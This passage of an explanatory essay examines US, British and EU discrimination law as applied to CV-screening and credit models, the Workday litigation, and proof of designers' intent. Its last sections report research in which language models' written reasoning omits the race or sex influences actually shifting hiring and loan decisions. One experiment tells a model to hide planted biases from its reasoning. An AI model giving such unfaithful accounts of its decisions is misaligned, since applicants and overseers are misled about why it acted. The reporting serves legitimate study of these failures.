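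This can happen because the same data can produce many different models. A developer chooses which inputs to include, how to handle missing entries and how complex the model may become, and the training software often starts from random numbers. Changing any of these produces a somewhat different model. Inputs also overlap. For example, the number of jobs someone has held and the average time they stayed in each carry much of the same information, so one model can rely on the first and another on the second, and both can predict about equally well. Nothing in this process ensures that the most accurate models disadvantage men and women equally.

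Researchers call this model multiplicity. Emily Black, Pauline Kim, Solon Barocas and two colleagues argued in 2024 that it means less discriminatory alternatives will often be available. If they are right, the third step matters much more than it used to. An employer may prove at the second step that it needs a model about as accurate as version B without proving that it needs version B itself.

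The employer could still object to the alternative in the table. It passes 560 people instead of 510, so the employer would have to conduct 50 more interviews, and a slightly smaller share of the people interviewed would be suitable. But the alternative also misses 25 fewer good applicants. Two models with the same overall accuracy can therefore differ in value to the employer, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a court would have to decide whether the difference matters.

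A less discriminatory alternative is harder to find than to describe. Chien and colleagues examined 15 American lawsuits, settlements and complaints about algorithmic discrimination, and put the search for an equally accurate but less discriminatory algorithm first among five problems on which investigators need better research. Part of the difficulty is statistical. An accuracy of 80.5% measured on 2,000 applicants has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a finding that two algorithms are equally accurate is only an estimate. And if an expert trains a thousand models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups, some of the improvement will be due to luck, so the expert ought to check that model on applicants who were not used to train or select it.

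### Do the three steps suit learned models?

Barocas and Selbst doubted in 2016 that disparate impact law could do much about biased models, mainly because of the second step, business necessity. Training a model means searching data for whatever predicts the chosen target. If an employer can meet the requirement by showing that its scores predict performance, almost any competently built model will pass. Pauline Kim reached a similar view a year later and called the doctrine "a poor fit" for algorithmic employment decisions.

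Version C illustrates their concern. The employer's records might confirm that people with employment gaps tend to resign sooner. Perhaps many were mothers who resigned because the employer refused them flexible hours. The correlation would be real, and it would give the employer the kind of evidence that Duke Power never had. But the employer would be using the consequences of its own policy as a reason to reject more mothers.

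Kim and Eisler argue, against the sceptics, that three properties of algorithms make a disparate impact easier to prove. They say the law was built to deal with human judgement, which is more opaque than any model. An algorithm is consistent because it applies the same criteria to everyone, while a manager may judge the same CV differently at different times of day. It is replicable, so an expert can run it again with altered inputs. It is also what they call flat, meaning that even an algorithm with billions of parameters has no mix of mood, office culture and unconscious prejudice to separate.

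Their argument is strongest at the first step. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, because thousands of local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. If a single model had made those decisions, the women could have pointed to one practice that affected them all. *Dukes* was about the rules for class actions rather than the merits of the women's claims, but the same difficulty arises whenever claimants must identify exactly what caused a disparity.

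Real hiring systems are not always this simple. Many recruiters treat a score as one consideration among several, which brings back human discretion. Vendors update their models, so the version an expert tests may not be the one that rejected the claimant. Language models also give different answers to the same question, although, as Kim and Eisler reply, the pattern across many applicants remains stable enough to measure.

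At the second step, they argue that an employer will have to explain why its model needs these particular inputs with these particular weights, and will struggle to do so if the model is inscrutable. That would answer Barocas and Selbst if courts demanded such an explanation, but a court might accept proof that the score as a whole predicts performance. The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument here, at least until judges decide what a model's user has to prove. At the third step, claimants can defeat even a well-validated model by showing that there is an equally accurate alternative. Barocas and Pauline Kim had both doubted the doctrine, yet they helped to write the 2024 paper on multiplicity.

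There are fewer successful lawsuits over algorithms than we would expect if algorithms are so easy to challenge. Kim and Eisler attribute this to missing information, since rejected applicants rarely know that a model evaluated them, let alone its results for everyone else.

"Intentional and Emergent Bias in AI Systems" cites a 2025 audit in *PNAS Nexus* as evidence that outsiders can measure bias in language models. Jiafu An, Difang Huang and two colleagues had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned the applicants names that signaled race and sex, so any systematic difference in scores had to come from the names rather than the qualifications. The models tended to give women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, and to give Black men lower ones. Depending on the employer's pass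 mark, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

A gap of that size would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule. If the favoured group passed at a rate of 30%, the other group would pass at 27% to 29%, a ratio of at least 0.90. With hundreds of thousands of applicants, however, the same gap would easily be statistically significant. The audit also shows the risk of checking one characteristic at a time. A company that compared all Black applicants with all white applicants would average the lower scores of Black men with the higher scores of Black women, and might find little difference. Gao and colleagues found no such penalty for Black names in the newer models they tested, but they asked for a yes-or-no decision instead of a score, so the two experiments did not measure quite the same thing.

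Kim and Eisler treat the audit as an example of disparate impact analysis, but it fits disparate treatment better, because it compares applicants much as *Manhart* does. Version C could pass such an audit perfectly, because it would penalise the same employment gap by the same amount whether the CV had a man's or a woman's name. An auditor would have to run it on the CVs of real applicants, among whom more women have gaps, to see that it rejects more women.

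## Is bias that works through a proxy intentional?

Version C's penalty for employment gaps disadvantages women more than men. Whether this is sex discrimination, and what kind, depends partly on why gaps are useful to the model and partly on the country. An American judge would mostly ask whether somebody chose the penalty to exclude women. A British or EU judge would look at how closely the penalty corresponds to sex, and could find direct discrimination even if nobody intended harm.

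### What remains after the column has gone

Developers often delete a protected characteristic from their data to try to prevent discrimination, but this can achieve little when another column reveals the same information. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, in which one column gives each person's relationship to the head of the household. All but one of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" are male, and all but three of the 2,331 listed as "wife" are female. Anyone who deleted the column for sex could still infer the sex of 45% of the people from these two labels, with four mistakes.

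A summary statistic can hide a proxy this strong. The relationship column has an association with sex of only 0.271, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable), because its other categories reveal much less about sex.

Inputs that reveal little separately can also reveal a lot together. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began admitting girls in a particular year. Neither attendance at the school nor age alone reveals much about a person's sex, but everyone who attended and is above a certain age is male. Or suppose a dataset contains many independent clues to sex, each right 60% of the time. The majority of 11 clues would be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 clues about 98% of the time. Real clues overlap, so combining them helps less than this, but a model with thousands of inputs can still infer sex without any single strong proxy.

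A model may be able to infer a characteristic such as sex from its inputs without relying on it. Weerts and colleagues call the ability to infer it proxy capacity and the reliance on it proxy use. For example, a photograph of a face reveals skin colour, but a model that processes the photograph may not rely on skin colour. A developer can test for capacity by training a second model to predict sex from the remaining inputs, and for use by changing the suspected proxy and checking whether the score changes. Changing a word such as "women's" is easy, but changing writing style is much harder because it's not obvious what the same CV would look like in a man's style.

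### Why the proxy predicts

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination more narrowly than disparate impact. A neutral-looking practice must disproportionately harm a protected group and be useful at least partly because it does so. This definition separates three situations that produce similar pass rates.

Sometimes a company picks the proxy in order to exclude the group. After American law barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of them refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods instead, a practice known as redlining. This is intentional discrimination disguised as a choice about location. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court also distinguished using a trait as a stand-in for a group from using a trait that is merely correlated with it. A company had dismissed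 an employee shortly before he qualified for a pension. The Court held that this alone did not prove age discrimination, because years of service are not the same thing as age. It would have been different if the company had targeted people close to a pension because it assumed they were old.

In other cases nobody wants to exclude anyone, but the proxy predicts only because it stands in for the group. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because many members have a family history of those cancers, so the model is using membership as a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not using membership as a proxy for race, although most of the customers who pay the higher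 price are Black. The insurer may not know that membership is connected to either genetics or race.

Finally, a feature may correlate with the group but predict the outcome for unrelated reasons. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) gives the example of postcodes in flood insurance, which provide real information about rivers and terrain even where they also correlate with race. In university admissions, a postcode has no such connection with merit, so it is more likely to be a proxy for something else. The lender Upstart may be another example of unrelated correlation. Its monitor found no proxies for race in the model, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, but Black applicants still had lower approval rates.

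Prince and Schwarcz's test is whether the feature would still predict the outcome in a model that included the protected characteristic. For version C, this means comparing people of the same sex. Suppose the employer's records cover 1,000 men, 100 with employment gaps, and 1,000 women, 400 with gaps. The model predicts who will resign within two years. The table shows the share who resigned under two different assumptions.

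| | Gaps only stand in for sex | Gaps predict for their own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Men without gaps | 20% | 24% |
| Men with gaps | 20% | 28% |
| Women without gaps | 30% | 24% |
| Women with gaps | 30% | 28% |
| Everyone without gaps | 24% | 24% |
| Everyone with gaps | 28% | 28% |

Under the first assumption, a gap makes no difference once sex is known, so version C discriminates by proxy. Under the second, a gap matters equally for men and women, and the penalty has an unequal effect without being a proxy for sex. A developer that has deleted the column for sex can see only the last two rows, which are identical, so it cannot tell which of these its model is doing.

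The answer can also differ between characteristics. If some applicants stopped work because of a long illness, and the illness makes them more likely to resign, the same penalty could be a proxy for disability without being one for sex.

More data can sometimes fix the problem. Prince and Schwarcz describe a job that depends on height and a model that has no height data. The model might infer applicants' sex from what they watch on Netflix, because sex is a rough guide to height. Once it has their actual heights, it no longer needs the proxy. Similarly, insurers used sex to predict car accidents because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, but sensors that record sudden braking can now measure care more directly. More data doesn't fix the problem for the Huntington's disease gene, because the gene causes the disease and no other variable can replace it. The additional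 data only gives the model more ways to infer who carries the gene.

Prince and Schwarcz conclude that proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids using a predictive trait and no permitted data captures its predictive power more directly. This is convincing for health and life insurance, but less so for hiring, where it is harder to argue that sex or race itself determines who works well. But biased labels can lead to proxy discrimination in hiring through the same mechanism. Version B learned to predict the choices of managers who preferred men. Sex helps to predict those choices, so a model without access to sex becomes more accurate by reconstructing it from other data.

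In American law, bias that works through a proxy is clearly intentional only if someone chose the proxy to exclude a group. Prince and Schwarcz classify unintended proxy discrimination as disparate impact. They assume that it becomes intentional if someone knows the model is discriminating and keeps using it, but that is hard to reconcile with *Feeney*, under which knowledge alone does not establish intent. A proxy also does not become an open classification because it correlates closely with a protected trait. Banks and colleagues think a model that recreates race from other data would probably not count as classifying people by race. They cite *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), in which the Supreme Court accepted a prosecutor's reason for removing jurors as race-neutral, although that reason was likely to exclude Latinos disproportionately. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that even a very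 close correlation with race would not have changed the result.

### Direct discrimination without a bad motive

In Britain and the EU, a close enough proxy counts as the characteristic itself. In the leading British case, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people into its swimming pool free once they had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay 75p. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men. The House of Lords still held, by three votes to two, that this was direct discrimination, because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex.

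British judges now explain the decision by saying that the rule corresponded exactly with sex. This means that everyone the rule disadvantaged, compared with people of the same age, was a man. As Weerts and colleagues point out, the rule doesn't have to disadvantage every man. Men over 65, for example, swam free. By this standard, version C's penalty is not direct discrimination, because men with employment gaps lose points too.

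The EU's Court of Justice applies a somewhat looser test, asking whether a criterion is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. The US Supreme Court had decided in 1976 that an employer could exclude pregnancy from its sickness benefits without discriminating by sex, and Congress had to pass a law to reverse that. In *WABE* (2021), the EU court said that a workplace ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. The narrower ban would also have applied to large political badges, so it did not single out religion exactly. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), however, the court refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

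Direct discrimination is usually unlawful however good the reason for it. EU law makes narrow exceptions, such as for genuine requirements of a job, and employers can also try to justify direct discrimination by age. British legislation lets financial firms use age to price risk. Outside such exceptions, accuracy is no defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), a Belgian consumer association challenged an EU provision that allowed countries to let insurers use sex in calculating premiums and benefits. The court struck the provision down with effect from December 2012, even though sex helps to predict claims. The result is close to that of *Manhart*, the American pension case.

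Proxies can partly undo a ruling that bars insurers from using sex as a factor. An insurer might instead predict some of the same claims from part-time work, which Weerts and colleagues mention as a possible proxy for sex. Because many men also work part-time, this would probably be indirect rather than direct discrimination, and the insurer could try to justify it.

In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal applied the ban on direct discrimination to a statistical credit-scoring system. The credit company Svea Ekonomi had refused credit in July 2015 to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes him as a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated area. The company's scoring system used gender, age, native language and place of residence, and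 the company had not examined his own finances. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000. Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, later told banks that the tribunal had allowed no exception for the use of gender, but that using other protected characteristics might be permissible if the law provided a justification.

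The Finnish system used sex as an input, so it did not need a proxy for it. Nobody had to prove that the company disliked men or Finnish speakers.

*CHEZ* (2015) shows that using a loose proxy can be direct discrimination too, if the protected characteristic is the reason for using it. The electricity company CHEZ normally installed its meters in Bulgaria about 1.7 metres up. In a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it put them on pylons six or seven metres up, saying that this prevented tampering. A shopkeeper in the district complained that she couldn't read her meter. The EU court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination whether or not she was Roma. It also held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. The court left that question to the Bulgarian court,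 but noted that the company had blamed tampering mainly on Roma people.

"Introduced or kept" resembles *Feeney*'s "selected or reaffirmed", but the tests differ. A company could fail the European test without wishing the Roma any harm if it sincerely wants to protect its meters but relies on a stereotype, even an unconscious one, about who damages them.

### Can a model discriminate directly by learning?

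*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argues that some bias in widely used algorithms could be direct discrimination. Most scholars had assumed that biased algorithms fell under the law on indirect discrimination. The paper's argument, which Kelly-Lyth restates in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023), extends the two routes in *James* and *CHEZ*.

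Bias that works through a proxy can be direct discrimination if the criterion is discriminatory in itself. If a model gives a lower score to a CV that names a girls' school than to one that names a boys' school, using that model is direct discrimination, just as it would be if the employer deducted the points by hand. Amazon's tool, which marked down graduates of women's colleges, would fall into this category.

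The more ambitious argument starts from unconscious bias. British law already treats a manager's decision as direct discrimination if the applicant's race or sex influenced it, even without the manager's knowledge. If a model learns from many such decisions to favour men's traits, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth see no reason to classify its decisions differently. Otherwise, oddly, an employer could gain a defence of justification simply by having software imitate its managers. On this argument, version B directly discriminates against women, although its bias is emergent.

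Campbell and Smith draw the line elsewhere in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2022). On their account, discrimination is direct only if the discriminator regards the protected characteristic as a factor in favour of the adverse treatment. Version B's developer and its customers don't regard being a woman as a reason to reject anyone, and it would be strange to say that the model does. The account has some appeal because it ties direct discrimination to somebody's reasons, but it is hard to reconcile with *James*, since Eastleigh's council didn't regard being a man as a reason to charge for swimming either.

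A more practical objection is that the category has no clear boundary. Weerts and colleagues, who include all three scholars who made the original argument, concede that the cases on unconscious bias, which judges have decided intuitively, offer no clear test for machines. Commentators have asked whether a proxy that overlaps 90% or 80% with the protected group would be enough. Weerts and colleagues suggest that the courts require a deterministic link, meaning that the person would not have met the criterion without the protected characteristic. That test would cover pregnancy but exclude most of the weak correlations that models use.

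The "but for" question can also treat too many cases as direct discrimination. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended, and she argued that it would not have happened but for her sex. She lost because her sex was only part of the background to the dismissal. Sex is also part of the background to almost everything on a CV, from hobbies to career breaks. If that were enough, nearly all indirect discrimination would count as direct.

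Even a full record of the training data might not show whether a model discriminates directly. Kelly-Lyth describes a model that favours slow speech and active verbs because they predict sales. These traits may make people better at selling, or the clients may prefer men and the model may have learned to predict whom they will like. The sales figures would look the same either way, but the second explanation could make the model directly discriminatory, because EU law doesn't accept customers' prejudices as a genuine requirement of a job.

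These uncertainties matter more because there is no defence for direct discrimination. Kelly-Lyth imagines an employer that replaces its biased managers with a tool that is still biased against women, but less so. If the bias is indirect, the employer can probably justify the tool as the least discriminatory option. If it is direct, the improvement is no excuse. The managers' unconscious bias was also direct discrimination, though harder to prove, so this result is less harsh than it seems.

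The argument is most persuasive for a feature like a girls' school, and for a model known to have been trained on prejudiced decisions. It is weaker where nobody can separate prejudice from real differences in the data. It also leaves out a common kind of bias that involves neither prejudiced decisions nor a proxy. For example, a facial recognition system may fail on Black women because it was trained on too few images of them. Kelly-Lyth thinks it would be artificial to deny that these women are disadvantaged because of race and sex, but existing interpretations of direct discrimination don't seem to cover them.

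### The same model on different sides of the line

The American and European categories match for some models and differ for others. The classifications below are the most likely ones, and courts have never considered several of them.

| Model | United States | Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone above an age limit (version A) | Disparate treatment | Direct, but the employer may try to justify it because the characteristic is age |
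| Uses sex openly because it improves predictions | Disparate treatment | Direct |
| Has learned to mark down women's colleges | Disputed | Direct |
| Has learned from biased managers to prefer men, through many weak proxies (version B) | Disparate impact | Disputed |
| Has learned to penalise employment gaps (version C) | Disparate impact | Indirect |
| Penalises gaps because an engineer wanted fewer women | Disparate treatment | Direct |

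The disagreement is greatest where a bias is emergent but closely tied to the protected group. An American employer that uses version B can defend it as a business necessity, and evidence that nobody wanted the model to prefer men would defeat a claim of disparate treatment. The same evidence would not help a British employer, and if the tribunal accepted that version B discriminates directly, neither would proof that the model predicts performance.

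## How can anyone prove what a model's designers intended?

Few developers would write down that they wanted a model to reject women. To prove intent, a claimant usually has to piece it together from ordinary working records that people wrote for other reasons. For a CV-screening model, the most useful records would probably be these:

| Record | What might point to a discriminatory purpose |
|---|---|
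| Written requirements | A customer asks for young staff, and the developer builds the filter |
| Feature list | An engineer adds a penalty for employment gaps without checking whether gaps predict performance |
| Labelling instructions | The developer tells the people who rate sample CVs to treat a career break as a lack of commitment |
| System prompt | Someone instructs a language model to prefer young men |
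| Test report | The developer finds a gap between men and women before release |
| Messages | A manager writes that customers will be glad to see fewer mothers |
| Rejected alternatives | The developer turns down an equally accurate model with a smaller gap |

Some kinds of evidence prove much more than others. An instruction to prefer young men is direct evidence of intent because it openly classifies people by age and sex. A test report proves only that the developer knew about a gap, and under *Feeney* knowledge is not enough to prove intent. The report is more useful alongside other records, such as a message in which a manager rejects a fix that would not have reduced accuracy.

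System prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a language model before it reads any CVs, are a fairly new kind of evidence. A judge can read one without an expert's help. But the deployer may have written it rather than the developer, and anyone with access can change it in seconds. If the company doesn't keep old versions, there may be no record of the prompt in use on the day someone applied.

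### Why outsiders rarely see the records

Rejected applicants often don't know that a model scored them. Those who suspect it can sue, but American courts dismiss a lawsuit early unless the complaint contains enough facts to make the claim plausible. Most facts about a developer's purpose are in its own files, which applicants can demand only in discovery. A court may dismiss the case before then because the complaint lacks those facts.

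The records may also be scattered across several companies. A vendor might build its screen on another company's language model and sell it to an employer that adds its own prompt. The labelling instructions, the test reports and the prompt would be in three different places. Government agencies can demand documents, but Chien and colleagues found that companies often give incomplete or inconsistent answers, either because they kept poor records or because they are withholding information.

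An investigator also needs the version of the model that was in use at the time, because testing the current one would reveal little about why someone lost a job three years ago. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, a bias towards white names in 2023 had become a bias of 0.61 percentage points towards Black names by 2024, and there was no significant gap by 2026.

Even the right version contains no explanation of its designers' choices. A hand-written rule, such as version A's cut-off, is visible in the code, but a learned model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An expert can learn something from the weights about what the model does, but not why an engineer picked the training data.

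Mahon Scoles (2026), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, reviews the American case law, mainly with housing claims in mind, and concludes that trade secrecy is less of an obstacle than many commentators fear. Judges weigh the claimant's need for a trade secret against the harm of disclosing it, and they can issue a protective order that restricts who sees it. They have been willing to order companies to hand over even the algorithm. When they refused, it was usually because the claimant had not explained why the material mattered. Mahon Scoles considers the early motion to dismiss a much bigger obstacle.

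Legal privilege is harder to overcome than trade secret protection. It protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made for the purpose of legal advice, and a claimant cannot defeat it simply by showing a strong need for the document.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* has revealed so far

The most closely watched American lawsuit over a hiring algorithm has run into most of these problems. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* describes his claim that he applied for one of them at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday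 in 2023 for both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Workday denies liability.

In July 2024, the federal court in Northern California dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination. He had alleged that Workday was "aware" of its tools' adverse effects, but the court held that this was not enough, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. He had offered no specific facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers and allowed the disparate impact claim to continue. The number and timing of the rejections, and the allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data, made it plausible that the software rejected Mobley for reasons other than his qualifications.

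The court added that Mobley could ask to restore the intentional claim if discovery produced evidence of intent. He could look for that evidence only because his other claim survived. If American law recognised only intentional discrimination, his federal case might have ended in July 2024, before he had seen any of Workday's internal documents.

The claimants suing Workday have so far obtained less in discovery than they wanted. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on their requests for Workday's bias tests, its customers' data on applicants, and reports on Workday's own workforce.

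Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over the tests. The claimants had argued that privilege protects communications rather than facts, and that test code written by data scientists is engineering. As Favro points out in *AI Governance*, Beeler agreed that the tests were relevant but accepted that they were privileged. Workday had stated that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were done for legal advice, and that it had not submitted the results to any regulator. Only people who needed the material to give legal advice could see it. In Beeler's view, the lawyers' choices about what to test could reveal their thinking, so the material was more than a set of facts.

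The claimants also objected that Workday had published an "AI Fact Sheet" telling the public that it tests for bias. Beeler held that merely mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. Workday might have lost the privilege if it had argued in court that the results proved its tools were fair, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*. A company can therefore advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret, as long as it doesn't rely on them in its defence.

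The claimants could have used the customers' data to calculate pass rates by race and age. But a party has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and Workday's contracts say that customers own their content, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. Customers could also ask a court to stop Workday from disclosing it. Beeler concluded that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. The claimants had already subpoenaed some of the customers, and several told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to agree on a solution.

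The claimants did win the workforce reports that Workday had prepared under federal equal-employment rules. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Beeler considered them relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities, because the company uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. But the reports are a weak substitute for the tests. The standard federal report, the EEO-1, counts employees by job category, race and sex. It leaves out rejected applicants and doesn't record age or disability, which are central to this case. Even if the reports proved that Workday knew of a disparity, the court had already held that awareness does not amount to intent.

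### Testing through lawyers

The district judge, Rita Lin, upheld the decision on the tests in June 2026 and called it "well-reasoned", Houston Harbaugh reports. It doesn't bind other courts, but law firms quickly began basing advice on it. Maatman and colleagues recommend that companies using AI to hire people put their lawyers in charge of bias testing. Houston Harbaugh adds that the lawyers should choose the data and methods from the start, and that companies should keep these tests separate from any that regulations require.

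There is a reasonable case for this. A company that expects its test results to appear in a lawsuit may not test, and the appeals court in *AFSCME* had a similar worry about pay studies. A company could also test privately, fix what it finds, and run the official test on the better model.

But the privilege is safest when few people see the results, and the engineers who could fix the model may not be among them. It also hides the most important evidence about version D, whose developer finds a gap and releases the model anyway. Outsiders with access to the model could still test it, but they would struggle to prove that the developer already knew about the gap. Ordinary messages between engineers could still be used as evidence, since copying in a lawyer does not make a message privileged. A careful company might therefore tell its engineers not to write about bias at all.

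### Can a model explain its own decisions?

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as a chain of thought. Several recent experiments suggest that reading this text isn't a good way for a claimant to find out whether race or sex was the real reason for a rejection.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race or sex. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in a simple set-up they hardly did. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants.

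The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the models' explanations. They looked especially closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which in one scenario selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10–11% more often. Changing the applicant's apparent race or sex reversed the decision for 63 CVs, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such unstated influences. Their method changes one feature of an application, checks whether decisions shift by more than chance would explain, and checks whether the model cited that feature as a reason. They counted an influence as unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30% of cases where the decision flipped. In hiring, five of the seven models had an unstated bias in favour of women, and five had one in favour of applicants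 with Black-sounding names or affiliations. The effects were about three to five percentage points.

One of their lending examples shows how convincing a false explanation can be. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one on the stated grounds that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Anyone who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it sensible.

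A mention of race in a model's response doesn't prove that race affected the decision. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's, but some of Grok's responses mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant.

The explanations still have some value. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, generate 500 chains of thought for each version of eight CVs. Sentences about the applicant being overqualified often pushed the model towards a rejection. Changing the name on a CV changed how often certain kinds of sentence appeared, which helped explain the bias. So a stated reason can contribute to a decision even though the model raises it more readily about some applicants than others, much as a manager might notice overqualification mainly in people they already doubt. An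 expert could find this pattern by comparing thousands of explanations, but not by reading a single one.

If an expert does establish that a model relies on race or sex, that would help a claim modelled on *Manhart*, where the test is whether the applicant would have received a different result but for her sex. It would not show what the designers intended, and the experiments give several reasons to distinguish a model's reliance on a trait from its designers' intent.

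In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the written instructions prohibited the bias that appeared. The researchers suspected that the company description was responsible, since it came from Meta's careers page and praised diversity. A judge looking for evidence of intent might have suspected the same. But when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity, the bias remained about as large.

Training can also produce a pattern that nobody would plausibly have designed. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. The models that had been through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model how to respond to people, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than others. The researchers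 compared ten of these models with versions that had not been through post-training and found that this stage had made the advantages roughly five times as large and more than doubled the disability penalty.

A developer is unlikely to have decided to help women and Black applicants while penalising disabled ones. Wang and colleagues point instead to the training examples. Olmo 3 is the only model family in their sample with fully public training data. The safety portion of its post-training data had 34% fewer examples supporting equality for disabled people than for gender equality, and 40% fewer than for racial equality. This shortage is one plausible but unproven cause of the penalty, and if it is the cause, the penalty was an oversight. A vendor that built a hiring tool on such a model might have had no part in choosing the examples.

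Intentional and learned biases can also look the same from outside. To check their method for detecting bias, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model's system prompt and told it to keep half of them out of its reasoning. The method caught 34 of the 40 secret biases. But it had flagged unplanted biases in the same way, and only the system prompt could show which biases had been planted.

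Looking inside the model doesn't settle the question either. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026), which studied medical and toxic text rather than hiring, found that sensitivity to race was spread over many internal units. Those units often responded to geography, language or culture as well. An expert is therefore unlikely to find a component that detects only race, let alone one that shows who intended it.

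### Ways to make proof easier

American courts sometimes infer intent from statistics. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a trucking company employed 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black, and it had hired all eight after the litigation began. The Supreme Court accepted these figures, together with testimony about individual cases, as proof of systematic intentional discrimination.

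Unequal results are weaker evidence of intent when they come from a learned model. If managers hire almost no Black drivers for years, prejudice is the obvious explanation, but a developer whose model passes fewer women than men can always blame the training data, and will often be right. Some patterns still suggest intent. A learned model usually lowers its scores gradually as age rises, so a screen that accepts 54-year-old women and rejects every woman of 55 looks like a rule that somebody wrote. An applicant who tested many birth dates could find such a cut-off without seeing the code.

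EU law helps claimants more by shifting the burden of proof. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid its staff individual supplements, but they could not see how it applied the criteria to their own pay. Women earned 6.85% less than men on average. The European Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women in a relatively large group earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. EU legislation now applies a similar approach more widely. Once claimants establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must disprove it. In an ordinary American case about one person's treatment, by contrast, the employer only has to offer a lawful reason, and the claimant must still persuade the court that the real reason was discriminatory.

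*Danfoss* fits version B well. If women could show that an employer's model passed them less often than men and that nobody could explain its scores, the uncertainty would count against the employer, which is better placed to demand an explanation from the developer. But the women would first need the pass rates, and a rejected applicant knows only her own result.

*Meister* (2012) deals with part of this problem. Galina Meister, a systems engineer born in Russia, applied twice for a software developer job at a German company. She met the requirements, but the company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. The court held that she had no right to find out whether the company had hired someone else, or on what basis. But it also held that a complete refusal to disclose information could be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. This gives companies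 a reason to answer applicants' questions, although they can still refuse if the other evidence against them is weak.

Shifting the burden of proof determines who loses when the court cannot find out what anyone intended, but it doesn't reveal the intent. This limitation matters less in Europe, where direct discrimination requires no bad motive, than it would in an American dispute about purpose.

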